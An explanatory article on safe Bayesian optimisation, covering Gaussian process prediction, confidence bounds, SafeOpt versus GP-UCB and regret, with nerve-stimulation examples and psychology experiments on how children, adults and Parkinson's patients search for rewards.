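# Safe exploration of unknown functions: how people and algorithms search for the best input without crossing a danger threshold

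## Searching for the best input when some outputs are dangerous

In safe exploration of an unknown function, a person or an algorithm repeatedly chooses an input and observes its output. The aim is to find the input with the highest output without ever trying one whose output falls below a danger threshold. The problem arises in medicine, robotics and the tuning of machines. Computer scientists have written algorithms for it, and psychologists have studied how people handle it.

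Setting a vagus nerve stimulator is a typical case. The device sits under the skin and sends electrical pulses to a nerve in the neck, often to reduce epileptic seizures. According to *Vagus Nerve Stimulation Therapy in Epilepsy*, neurologists usually start at a current of 0.5 milliamperes (mA) and raise it by 0.125 to 0.25 mA at a time, up to a maximum of 3.5 mA. That makes 12 to 24 steps, most of which have required a visit. A table of good settings would not replace the search, because subjects respond very differently to the same stimulation, as *Using neural biomarkers to personalize dosing of vagus nerve stimulation* reports. The neurologist also can't safely try every setting. *A closed loop fully automated wireless vagus nerve stimulation system* gives bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat, as an example of the side effects that make supervision essential. The safety margin can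 be even smaller in the brain, where slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure, as Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) warn in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*. They also point out that a single measurement reveals little. In one experiment with deep brain stimulation, the current shifted patients' reaction times by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

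Suppose the clinic sums up each setting in one score, high when seizures are rare and low when side effects are bad. The score as a function of the current is the objective function, f. Nobody knows f in advance. Trial number t, at input x_t, returns a noisy result

$$y_t = f(x_t) + n_t,$$

where n_t is random error. Some score h is the danger threshold, and an input x is safe if f(x) ≥ h. The search begins from a starting point, an input already known to be safe (here 0.5 mA), and it has to finish within a limited number of trials. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, state the task in essentially these terms: find the input with the highest f(x), while keeping f(x_t) ≥ h in every round.

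The search is difficult because the safe inputs are also unknown. The device's 3.5 mA ceiling is known, so anyone can respect it by checking a setting before using it. But the neurologist can learn only from trials what current slows a particular patient's heart, and those trials must follow the safety rule too.

### Exploration, exploitation and why neighbours must be alike

The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from gambling. In a multi-armed bandit problem, which the statistician Herbert Robbins introduced in 1952, a player repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines ("arms") to pull. Each arm gives random rewards around an unknown average. Here, each input is an arm and each output is a reward. Exploitation means pulling the arm that looks best so far. Exploration means pulling an arm whose reward is uncertain to learn about it, usually by giving up some immediate reward.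 *Better safe than sorry* (Schulz, Huys and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the dilemma with a cook who wants to impress dinner guests with a new dish, has time to test a few combinations of ingredients, and must avoid the poisonous ones.

In the classic bandit problem, the goal is to earn the largest total reward over all pulls. In the variant called best-arm identification, only the final answer counts. Sui and colleagues gave their algorithm the second goal, whereas Schulz and colleagues paid their participants according to the sum of their outputs. This difference matters when comparing people with algorithms, because every poor exploratory trial reduces the earnings of a person paid by the sum but doesn't lower the score of an algorithm judged only on its final answer.

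A bandit problem also assumes that choices have no after-effects, so pulling an arm does not change the machine. Sui and colleagues contrast this with the more general setting of reinforcement learning, in which each action moves the learner into a new state and safety may mean being able to return. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) tuned spinal cord stimulation for a paralysed patient. The assumption is an idealisation for patients, and they concede that it means assuming the patient's condition and responses do not improve over time.

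In the classic bandit, the payoff of one arm gives no information about the others, but a player with enough time can still find the best arm by trying them all. With a danger threshold, the player can't safely try them all. If the score at 0.5 mA is unrelated to the score at 0.75 mA, no amount of data from 0.5 mA can justify trying 0.75 mA, and the search never leaves its starting point. The 2015 paper calls this "clearly a hopeless task" without assumptions about f, so it assumes a starting point and some similarity between the outputs of nearby inputs.

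A small calculation shows what similarity buys. Ignore noise for the moment, and suppose that the patient's score cannot change by more than L = 4 points per milliampere. The threshold is h = 2 and the score at 0.5 mA is 5. An untried current x is then certainly safe if

$$f(x') - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

for some current x' already tried. From x' = 0.5 this gives 5 − 4|x − 0.5| ≥ 2, so every current up to 1.25 mA is safe. The neurologist tries 1.25 mA and finds a score of 6, which extends the safe range to 2.25 mA. Had the score been 3, the range would have grown only to 1.5 mA.

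In an ordinary bandit, exploration reduces uncertainty about where the best arm is. Under a safety threshold, it also determines which inputs the searcher may try next, so a trial with a mediocre score can be worth making if it shows that other settings are safe. But if the score fell below the threshold of 2 between 2.3 and 2.6 mA and then rose to its highest value at 3 mA, a search that relies on the calculation above could not get to 3 mA. It could find at most the reachable optimum, which is the best input it can get to by safe steps from its starting point.

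Noisy results never reveal f(x') exactly, so Sui and colleagues estimate it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives every untried input a prediction and an uncertainty. Their 2015 algorithm still uses the limit on slope, while modified versions rely on the Gaussian process alone. The reasoning is the same, except that inputs are judged "safe with high probability" rather than "certainly safe". People seem to need similar estimates when there is a danger threshold. In *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) point out that a person also has to learn about the regions where rewards are low in this case, whereas without a threshold they can do well while knowing little about them.

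### Four kinds of safety rule

"Safe" has at least four meanings in the literature on learning and optimisation, and results obtained under one do not carry over to another.

| Rule | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for bad outcomes | maximise $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\omega(G)$ | Each crash of a robot during tuning enters the data as a fixed bad score |
| Budget on expected harm | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le \xi$ | A robot at a disaster site may enter hazardous areas, up to a set average amount |
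| Constraint on the final answer | $g(\hat{x}) \ge h$ | The controller finally chosen must track its target closely enough; test runs need not |
| Constraint on every trial | $f(x_t) \ge h$ for all t | No stimulation pattern tried on a patient may be painful |

A penalty puts harm and benefit on one scale, so no setting is forbidden outright. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) uses G for the total reward, ω(G) for a measure of risk, such as the variance of G or the probability of failure, and λ for the weight on that risk. If a failure subtracts 20 points, a setting with a 10 per cent chance of failure loses 2 points on average, and it is still preferred whenever its benefit exceeds that of the safe alternative by more than 2. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026)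 describes the fixed penalty as a simple heuristic for experiments that crash, but notes that setting it well may take considerable expert knowledge.

A budget limits harm separately from reward. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. One of the most popular gives each action a cost c_t, discounts later costs by a factor γ, and requires the expected total to stay within ξ. An expectation can hide how harm is distributed across runs. Suppose a robot stays out of a forbidden area in 95 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps there in each of the other five. If each of those steps counts as a violation, the robot averages five violations per run but has only a 5 per cent chance of committing any. A second robot that commits exactly one violation in every run has an average five times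 lower, though it is certain to do harm. The probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations, so a tight enough budget also limits the probability. However, a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a limit on expected cost and a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set as related but not equivalent.

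Bayesian optimisation uses a probabilistic model of f to guide the search. In constrained Bayesian optimisation, only the final answer has to be acceptable. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a controller tuned to use as little energy as possible. Without a limit on tracking error, the optimum would be a controller that does nothing. The final setting must respect that limit, but settings tried during the search may violate it. This is sensible in a simulator or on a sturdy test bench. Some versions allow a fixed number of violations during the search, which is a middle ground between constraining only the final answer and constraining every trial.

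In the strict sense, safe exploration means that every trial must satisfy a safety constraint, and the methods that aim for this are called safe Bayesian optimisation. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a chemical reactor whose temperature must never pass a critical value, even during the search for the best way to run it. Because the data are noisy, no algorithm can guarantee this. The 2015 guarantee is that, if its assumptions hold, the probability that all inputs tried during the run are safe is at least 1 − δ, for a small δ that the user picks.

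The experiments on people don't quite fit this scheme. Participants were told to avoid outputs below h, and a threshold round ended at the first such output. For someone who cared only about the bonus, this amounts to a penalty that shrinks as the round goes on. An output below h on the first of ten trials costs the participant that trial's reward and nine further chances to earn, while on the last trial it costs only that trial's reward.

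### What the threshold applies to

In the nerve stimulator example, one score measured both how good a setting was and whether it was acceptable, so the threshold applied to the objective function itself. The 2015 paper and the experiments on people also work this way. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does too, counting a flight controller as safe if its performance measure stays above a minimum. Often, however, benefit and danger are different quantities. The 2018 paper by Sui and colleagues therefore introduces separate safety functions g_1, …, g_n, each with its own threshold h_i, and requires g_i(x_t) ≥ h_i for all of them at every trial. For example, a therapist might use a patient's grip strength as the objective and their reported comfort as the safety function.

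When the threshold applies to f itself, the best input overall is always safe, because its output is at least as high as that of the safe starting point. The only danger comes from the inputs tried while searching for it. When the threshold applies to a separate safety function, the input with the highest f may itself be unsafe, so the threshold can change which input is the right answer as well as how to search for it.

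When observations are noisy, a safety rule has to specify whether the true output or the observed result must stay above h. Sui and colleagues define safety by the true output, f(x). Under this definition, an input is safe if f(x) lies above h, even when noise pushes the reading below it, and a reading above h does not prove that the input was safe. Stenger and colleagues instead apply the safety constraint to the noisy value of each trial, and Schulz and colleagues ended a round when the participant's observed result fell below the threshold.

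The gap between the two standards can be large. If the noise is normally distributed, an input whose true output is one standard deviation of the noise above h has about a 16 per cent chance of giving a result below h. Ten trials at such inputs have about an 82 per cent chance of including at least one result below h. At two standard deviations, the figures are 2.3 and 21 per cent. An algorithm could therefore be right about the safety of every input it tries and still lose a fair share of threshold rounds. To survive them reliably, it would need a margin for the noise as well as one for its uncertainty about f.

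Whether the safety threshold should apply to the true output or to each noisy observation depends on the source of the noise. If a patient misjudges a rating scale, a low rating harms nobody, so only the true output matters. But if the patient's response varies from one pulse to the next, a bad response does harm even when the average is acceptable.

### Where the problem came from

Work on safe exploration in control and reinforcement learning goes back at least to 2008, and bandit algorithms that model f with a Gaussian process to 2010. Those bandit algorithms accept low rewards early on to get better ones later, which a danger threshold rules out. In 2015, Sui, Krause and colleagues presented SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only inputs it can show to be safe with high probability, and tested it on film recommendation and spinal cord stimulation. Krause also co-wrote a 2016 paper with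 Schulz and colleagues that gave people recruited online a version of the problem and used SafeOpt's classification of inputs to describe their choices. That paper was a preliminary version of a 2018 article by Schulz, Krause and colleagues. The psychological work kept the unknown function, the danger threshold and the safe starting point, but it applied the threshold to noisy results and rewarded people for the sum of the outputs instead of the final answer.

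## Predicting untried inputs from a few results

The nerve stimulator example used a fixed limit on slope to work out a range of safe currents from one score. That calculation assumes that the score falls at the steepest possible rate all the way, and it ignores noise. Gaussian process regression replaces the fixed limit with probabilities, which it updates after each result. Safe Bayesian optimisation uses the predicted output and its standard deviation at each untried input to decide which inputs it may try. Schulz and colleagues also use Gaussian process regression to model how people generalise.

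### The prior and the kernel

The prior is the distribution over functions before any trial. If the prior is a Gaussian process, then by definition the outputs at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two functions determine that distribution: the mean function m(x), which is the expected output at x, and the kernel k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′.

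Most users set the mean to zero or another constant. Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, only three reported anything else. Nearly everything the model assumes about f is therefore in the kernel. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where s² is the prior variance of each output and ℓ is the length-scale. The outputs of two inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two length-scales the correlation is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01.

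Some papers write the kernel differently, so their parameter values can't be compared directly. Schulz and colleagues divide the squared distance by a single parameter λ, which equals 2ℓ², so a λ of 2 in their work means a length-scale of 1.

The squared exponential kernel assumes that f is very smooth, with derivatives of every order. Matérn kernels have an extra parameter for smoothness and allow rougher functions. Stenger and colleagues recommend either kind as a starting point for tuning controllers, since comparisons between them have been ambiguous.

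### From results to a prediction

Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2026), in *Sequential Inference for Gaussian Processes*, give a small example without noise. Someone has observed a function at inputs 0, 1 and 2.5 and wants to predict its value at 2. The prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and the covariance between two outputs is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between their inputs. Conditioning the joint normal distribution on the three results gives the prediction

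$$-0.104\,y(0) + 0.328\,y(1) + 0.744\,y(2.5),$$

with a variance of about 0.30. If the three results were 1, 2 and 3, the prediction would be 2.78 with a standard deviation of 0.55.

The nearest result gets the largest weight. The furthest gets a small negative weight because the results at 0 and 1 are correlated. Given the value at 1, a lower value at 0 means the function was rising, which is a reason to predict a slightly higher value at 2.

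The general formulas do the same for any number of noisy results. After t trials, the posterior mean and variance at an input x are

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here **y**_t is the list of results so far, and **k**_t(x) is the list of covariances between the output at x and the output at each tried input. The matrix K_t holds the covariances among the outputs at the tried inputs, σ_n² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. Adding σ_n²I to K_t adds the noise variance to each diagonal entry. The formulas assume a prior mean of zero and normally distributed noise.

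The second formula starts from the prior variance k(x, x) and subtracts the amount by which the trials reduce it. The formula does not include the results **y**_t, so for a fixed kernel and noise variance, the uncertainty depends only on where the searcher has made trials. An unexpectedly low result changes the prediction but leaves the same standard deviation as an expected result would.

### What the length-scale and the noise variance do

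The length-scale controls how far a result's influence extends. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares length-scales from 0.1 to 10 on a range of inputs 25 units wide. With a length-scale of 0.1, the outputs at inputs 5 and 10 are essentially unrelated, and the uncertainty returns to its prior level a very short distance from a tried input. With a length-scale of 10, the same two outputs have a correlation of 0.88, the plausible functions wiggle less, and a handful of results is enough to predict most of the range.

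The noise variance determines how strongly each result affects the model's predictions. Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and a single trial gives a result of 2. Without noise, the model predicts 2 at that input with no uncertainty, so repeating the trial would add no information. With a noise variance of 0.25, the prediction is 2/1.25 = 1.6, because the model treats part of the high result as noise. The standard deviation there is still 0.45, and repeating the trial would reduce it.

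The variance σ_t²(x) measures uncertainty about the true output f(x). A new reading at x also includes noise, so its variance is larger, at σ_t²(x) + σ_n² (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025). Someone who must keep every reading above the danger threshold, like the participants in the threshold rounds, needs to use the larger variance.

The usual way to set the length-scale and variances is to pick the values that make the observed results most probable, but Stenger and colleagues warn that these estimates can be poor early in a search, when there are few observations. To estimate the noise, they suggest running the initial setting several times before the search begins, as a neurologist could do at 0.5 mA. The length-scale is harder to estimate because repeating one setting doesn't show how quickly the score changes between settings. A length-scale that is too long can make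 unsafe inputs look safe.

### How far one good result reaches

To turn a prediction into a safety decision, the algorithm computes confidence bounds,

$$l_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta\,\sigma_t(x), \qquad u_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta\,\sigma_t(x).$$

The number β sets how conservative the bounds are. The certified set contains the inputs whose lower bound l_t(x) is at least h, and the algorithm may try only those.

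In a simple example, the prior mean and the danger threshold are both 0, and the prior variance and length-scale are both 1. Before any trial, each input is therefore as likely to be unsafe as safe. One noiseless trial at input 0 gives a result of 2. For an input at distance d from 0, the correlation with the tried input is exp(−d²/2), the prediction is 2 exp(−d²/2) and the variance is 1 − exp(−d²).

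| Distance d | Prediction | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 0.83 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | −0.38 | −1.17 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 | −2.70 |

The prediction stays above the threshold at every distance, but it approaches zero while the standard deviation grows towards 1. The certified set ends at a distance of √(ln 2), about 0.83, when β = 2 and at about 0.61 when β = 3.

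The general formula takes only a few lines. Let y be the result, with y > 0, and let ρ be the correlation between the tried input and the new one. The prediction is ρy and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²), so the lower bound is at least zero when

$$\rho y \ge \beta\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Squaring both sides and collecting the terms in ρ² gives

$$\rho^2 \ge \frac{\beta^2}{y^2+\beta^2}.$$

For the squared exponential kernel, ρ² = exp(−d²/ℓ²). Taking logarithms then gives

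$$d \le \ell\,\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{y^2}{\beta^2}\right)}.$$

If the prior standard deviation is s instead of 1, y/s takes the place of y.

How far one can safely step depends on the height of the known result, the assumed smoothness (length-scale ℓ) and the chosen caution (β). The distance is proportional to ℓ, so doubling ℓ doubles the step. A higher result helps much less: with β = 2, a result of 2 allows a step of 0.83, and doubling that step would take a result of about 7.7. Only the height comes from the trial itself, while someone has to choose β and assume or estimate ℓ.

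For results that are low compared with β, the formula is close to d ≤ ℓy/β. This is the slope calculation from the nerve stimulator example, with β/ℓ as the steepest slope. For higher results the two differ, because the slope rule would let the step grow in proportion to y without limit.

The shape of the kernel matters as well as its length-scale. With β = 2 and a result of 2, the correlation has to be at least 0.71 whatever the kernel. With a length-scale of 1, the correlation drops to that level at a distance of 0.62 for a Matérn kernel that assumes functions with only one derivative (smoothness parameter 3/2), and at 0.35 for the roughest common Matérn kernel (parameter 1/2).

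Noise shrinks the certified set too. If the result of 2 has a noise variance of 0.25, the distance for β = 2 falls from 0.83 to 0.60. If the next reading must also stay above the threshold, not just the true output, the limit is 0.38. With a noise variance of 1, a single result of 2 isn't enough to certify even the input that produced it. The searcher can still repeat the trial if that input is the starting point, which is known to be safe on other grounds. Four results averaging 2 restore the distance to 0.60, and sixteen raise it to 0.78. A cautious searcher may therefore have good reason to repeat a setting that already looks fine.

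The example also depends on the threshold being equal to the prior mean. Far from any data, the prediction returns to the prior mean and the standard deviation to its prior value. With β = 2, the lower bound in this example never falls below −2, so if the threshold were −2.5, the algorithm would certify every input as safe before its first trial, based entirely on the prior. The prior mean is usually set to zero by default, but it deserves more care in a safe search.

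### One input or every input

If the model is right, the true output at a given input has a 2.3 per cent chance of falling below the lower bound when β = 2, and a 0.135 per cent chance when β = 3. Schulz and colleagues set β to 3 because the output should then stay above the threshold about 99.9 per cent of the time. That figure applies to a single input at a single moment. The shaded bands in most plots of Gaussian processes also apply to each input separately. For example, *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) draws a band of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, which has a 95 per cent chance of containing f(x) at any one x. The chance that the whole curve lies inside the band is lower.

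Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, write out both kinds of guarantee. With β_t for the multiplier after t results, the weaker kind is

$$\text{for all } x, t:\quad P\big(|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\sigma_t(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

and the stronger, uniform kind is

$$P\big(\text{for all } x, t:\ |f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\sigma_t(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

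The two statements differ only in where "for all" appears. In the first, each input has its own small chance of error, so an error somewhere can become likely over many inputs and trials. In the second, the chance of any error at all is at most δ.

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, get from one to the other by adding up the chances of error. At one input and one time, the true output lies more than β standard deviations from the prediction with a probability of at most exp(−β²/2). With N inputs and T trials there are NT such statements, so the chance that any of them fails is at most NT exp(−β²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

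$$\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(NT/\delta)}.$$

For 100 inputs, ten trials and a 5 per cent chance of error, β is 4.45. In the worked example, this would shrink the certified distance to 0.43, about half the distance for β = 2. If the number of trials isn't fixed in advance, β has to grow slowly as the search goes on. (Srinivas and colleagues, and later Sui and colleagues, write β for the square of the multiplier, so their β = 16 corresponds to β = 4 here.) A continuous range contains infinitely many inputs, so the sum can't be used directly, and the proofs instead use a fine grid and add an allowance for how much f can change between grid points.

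If f were truly a random draw from the prior, a safe search would need only a weaker guarantee than the uniform one. Posterior probabilities would stay correct however the algorithm used past results to pick its next input. With β = 3, each trial would therefore have at most a 0.135 per cent chance of being unsafe, and ten trials together at most 1.35 per cent, however many inputs there were to choose from. The uniform guarantee would still be needed to claim that the whole certified set is safe.

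A patient's response curve is one fixed function, not a random draw from a Gaussian process, so the only randomness is in the noise. A run of readings inflated by noise can push the lower bound at some input too high, and the algorithm may choose that input because its bound is high. A guarantee for an input chosen in advance doesn't cover an input chosen this way.

For a fixed function, the theory replaces the prior probability with a limit B on the norm of f, which measures how large and irregular f is relative to the kernel. For instance, a single kernel-shaped bump of height 2 has norm 2. If the results are noiseless, β can equal B and the bounds hold with certainty. The certified distance of 0.61 in the worked example is then safe for every function with a norm of at most 3. Srinivas and colleagues note that neither the random setting nor the fixed one includes the other, because a random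 draw from a Gaussian process such as the ones used here has an infinite norm.

With noise, β must also cover the errors in the readings. Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound of this kind, and Sui and colleagues used it for their 2015 safety guarantee. In the notation used here it is

$$\beta_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)},$$

where γ_t is the information gain, the most that t results could reveal about f. With B = 2, γ_t = 3, ten trials and δ = 0.05, this gives a β of about 366, which would certify almost nothing beyond the starting point. Later proofs are far tighter. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) uses a bound derived from work by Flynn and Reeb. When the noise variance in the model matches the scale of the real noise, it reduces to

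$$\beta_t = \sqrt{B^2 + 2\gamma_t + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

The same numbers now give a β of 4.0, and the guarantee still holds for all inputs and all times together.

Tighter bounds let an algorithm identify more actions as safe without weakening the guarantee. Teutsch and colleagues treat the uncertainty from missing data and the uncertainty from noise separately, instead of multiplying one standard deviation by one β. They compared their bound with others on a simulated control task, counting the states in which a controller could find an action that was safe according to each bound. A widely used bound from 2013 gave the lowest count. Their bound gave the highest when there was plenty of data, but a 2021 bound did slightly better when there was little.

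All of these fixed-function bounds require the right kernel and a valid limit B, but users rarely have a firm basis for choosing either when the function is unknown. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation just set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. They think this often invalidates the theoretical guarantee, though it may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

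## How algorithms and people search when nothing is forbidden

A safe algorithm uses the lower confidence bound to decide which inputs it may try. Without a danger threshold, an algorithm may try any input and only has to choose the most useful one. Srinivas and colleagues consider two simple rules that do this badly. Always trying the input with the highest prediction is too greedy and tends to get stuck on a minor peak. Always trying the input with the largest standard deviation is a good way to learn the whole function, but it wastes trials on regions where the output is clearly low.

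### The upper confidence bound rule

Their own algorithm, GP-UCB, combines the two. For trial t it picks

$$x_t = \arg\max_x\ \mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

which is the input with the highest upper confidence bound. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and β sets its size. Wu (2019), in *Guided by generalization and uncertainty*, gives an example with β = 0.5. An option with a predicted reward of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 scores 65. It narrowly beats a better-known option with a prediction of 64 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 64.5. If the uncertain option turns out to be poor, its upper bound falls and the search moves elsewhere.

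This rule conflicts with safety in the earlier example, which has one noiseless result of 2 at input 0 and a danger threshold of 0. With β = 3, the upper bound is 2 at the tried input, where no uncertainty remains, and close to 3 far away, where the prediction has returned to 0. GP-UCB would next try an input 1.09 away from the first, where the upper bound peaks at 3.61. But the lower bound there is −1.39, which is below the threshold. A safe algorithm with the same β could go no further than 0.61 from the first input.

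The general case is just as simple. At an input whose output has correlation ρ with a result y, the upper bound is yρ + β√(1 − ρ²). This is highest when ρ² = y²/(y² + β²), which for the squared exponential kernel means a distance of

$$d = \ell\,\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{\beta^2}{y^2}\right)}.$$

The formula for the furthest certified input is the same with y and β swapped, so in this example GP-UCB picks an input outside the certified set whenever β is larger than y. The table gives the distances for β = 3 and the model's probability that the input GP-UCB picks is unsafe.

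| Result at input 0 | Distance GP-UCB moves | Furthest certified distance | Chance that GP-UCB's choice is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 0.32 | 37% |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.01 | negligible |

After a poor result, the unconstrained search moves further away because there is little to gain nearby, whereas the safe search has to take a smaller step. Raising β makes the unconstrained search explore further from the inputs already tried but keeps the safe search closer to them.

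### The probability-of-improvement rule

An older rule, which Kushner proposed in 1964, picks the input most likely to beat the best output so far, f⁺. In its general form it maximises

$$\mathrm{PI}(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x) - f^{+} - \xi}{\sigma(x)}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ξ is the smallest improvement that counts.

With ξ = 0, the rule explores very little and can get stuck at a local optimum, as *MTRBO* (2026) points out. In the one-result example, the chance of beating 2 is 16 per cent at a distance of 1, 31 per cent at 0.5 and 46 per cent at 0.1, so the rule would move away from the known input in the smallest steps available. A positive ξ leads to larger steps. The best distance is 0.67 if an improvement has to be at least 0.5, and 0.90 if it has to be at least 1. But the rule still doesn't account for how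 far an improvement might exceed ξ, so *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) prefers expected improvement, which does.

Replacing f⁺ + ξ with the danger threshold h in the same formula gives the probability that an input is safe. A searcher who maximised that probability in the example would keep repeating input 0.

### What regret measures

Theorists usually judge unconstrained search by its regret, which is the output lost by not knowing the best input x* from the start:

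$$r_t = f(x^*) - f(x_t), \qquad R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

If the highest possible score is 10 and four trials have true scores of 5, 6, 9 and 10, the regrets are 5, 4, 1 and 0, and the cumulative regret R_T is 10. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret, R_T/T, approaches zero as the number of trials T grows. The best trial is at least as good as the average one, so such an algorithm eventually finds inputs with scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

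*Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) uses the confidence bounds to explain why GP-UCB achieves this. Suppose f lies within its bounds everywhere. Then f(x*) is at most the upper bound at x*, which is at most the upper bound at the chosen input x_t. Also, f(x_t) is at least the lower bound at x_t. The regret of the trial is therefore at most the gap between the two bounds at x_t, which is 2βσ_{t−1}(x_t). A trial can have high regret only if f was very uncertain at x_t, and in that case the result removes a lot of uncertainty, so high-regret trials must become rare.

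For the squared exponential kernel with d input dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues proved that cumulative regret over T evaluations grows no faster than roughly √(T(log T)^{d+1}). Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, lowered the bound to √(T(log T)²) for functions drawn from a known Gaussian process, so the power of the logarithm no longer rises with the number of dimensions.

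Regret measures how far each trial falls short of the maximum, regardless of whether the trial was dangerous. Ten trials that each fall 1 point short add up to the same regret as one trial that falls 10 points short, even if only the latter injures a patient. A no-regret algorithm, whose average regret approaches zero, could therefore keep making unsafe trials indefinitely, provided they became rare enough. A safe search may never bring its average regret to zero, even if it finds the best input it can safely reach, because a better one may lie out of reach.

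### How people search when nearby rewards are similar

In *Generalization guides human exploration in vast decision spaces*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2018) tested whether people search in a similar way. They ran three online experiments with 81, 80 and 80 participants, who clicked on tiles to collect noisy rewards. Neighbouring tiles had similar rewards. The first experiment used a line of 30 tiles, and the other two used grids of 11 by 11. The rewards in the third came from crop yields in real fields. Each round began with one tile revealed. Participants then had 5 or 10 clicks on the line and 20 or 40 on the grids, too few to open every tile. They could click on any tile, including those already opened, and a low reward never ended a round.

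The researchers paid some participants for their average reward and others for the highest reward they found. In theory, these goals require different amounts of exploration, but the two groups found equally high maximum rewards in all three experiments. Participants also clicked much closer to their previous tile than they would have by chance.

The researchers fitted models to participants' choices in some rounds and tested how well they predicted choices in the others. The most successful model used Gaussian process regression to predict the reward of each tile, with the length-scale measuring how far a person generalises. It then scored the tiles with the upper confidence bound rule, in which β measures how much a person values uncertainty. A "temperature" parameter allowed for random choices. This model predicted best for 56 of the 81 participants on the line. On the grids, a version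 that also gave extra weight to tiles near the last click predicted best for 61 of 80 participants, and for 48 of 80 with the crop yields. Models that used only the predicted reward or only the uncertainty did worse.

The evidence for generalisation is weaker with the crop yields. When both models included a preference for nearby tiles, the model that generalised predicted people's choices no better on average than the model that learned about each tile separately. Simulations still supported generalisation, because models without it improved much more slowly than people did.

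The typical β was about 0.5 in all three experiments, so people sought out uncertainty, but only mildly. Taken at face value, a β of 0.5 in the one-result example would move the search 0.25 from an input that gave a result of 2, which is well inside the certified set even for β = 3. People's ordinary search may therefore look cautious even without a threshold.

People also generalised over shorter distances than the rewards warranted. On the line, the true length-scale was 2 tiles in smooth environments and 1 in rough ones, but the median estimate for participants was 0.5 in both. They behaved as if the rewards on neighbouring tiles had a correlation of 0.14, when the true correlation was 0.88 in smooth environments and 0.61 in rough ones. On the generated grids, the estimates were 0.78 for smooth environments and 0.75 for rough ones.

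This need not be a mistake. Wu simulated searches in which the model's length-scale differed from the true one. Assuming too short a length-scale mostly gave better results than assuming too long a one, and sometimes beat the correct value, probably because a searcher who generalises too far dismisses untried regions on little evidence. With a danger threshold, assuming too short a length-scale would also make the search more cautious, because it shortens the steps that can be certified as safe.

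### How the search varies with age, medication and surroundings

*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) applied the same model to 281 people aged 5 to 55, who had 25 choices per round on an 8-by-8 grid. Rewards rose with age. The youngest children kept opening new tiles, mostly next to the last one, and seldom returned to a good tile. This extra exploration did not lead them to higher maximum rewards. In the fitted model, generalisation increased until about age 13, while the uncertainty bonus fell until about 9 and randomness until about 8. After those ages, none of the three changed reliably. The study compared different people at different ages, so it can't show how any one person changes.

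Even among adults, a large uncertainty bonus can reduce rewards. Meder, Sterf and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, randomly assigned 68 patients with Parkinson's disease to do the task either after taking levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, or shortly before their next dose. The 35 controls had nerve damage outside the brain. Patients tested before their dose barely improved their rewards during a round. They returned to an opened tile on only 3 per cent of choices, compared with 16 per cent for patients on medication and 26 per cent for controls.

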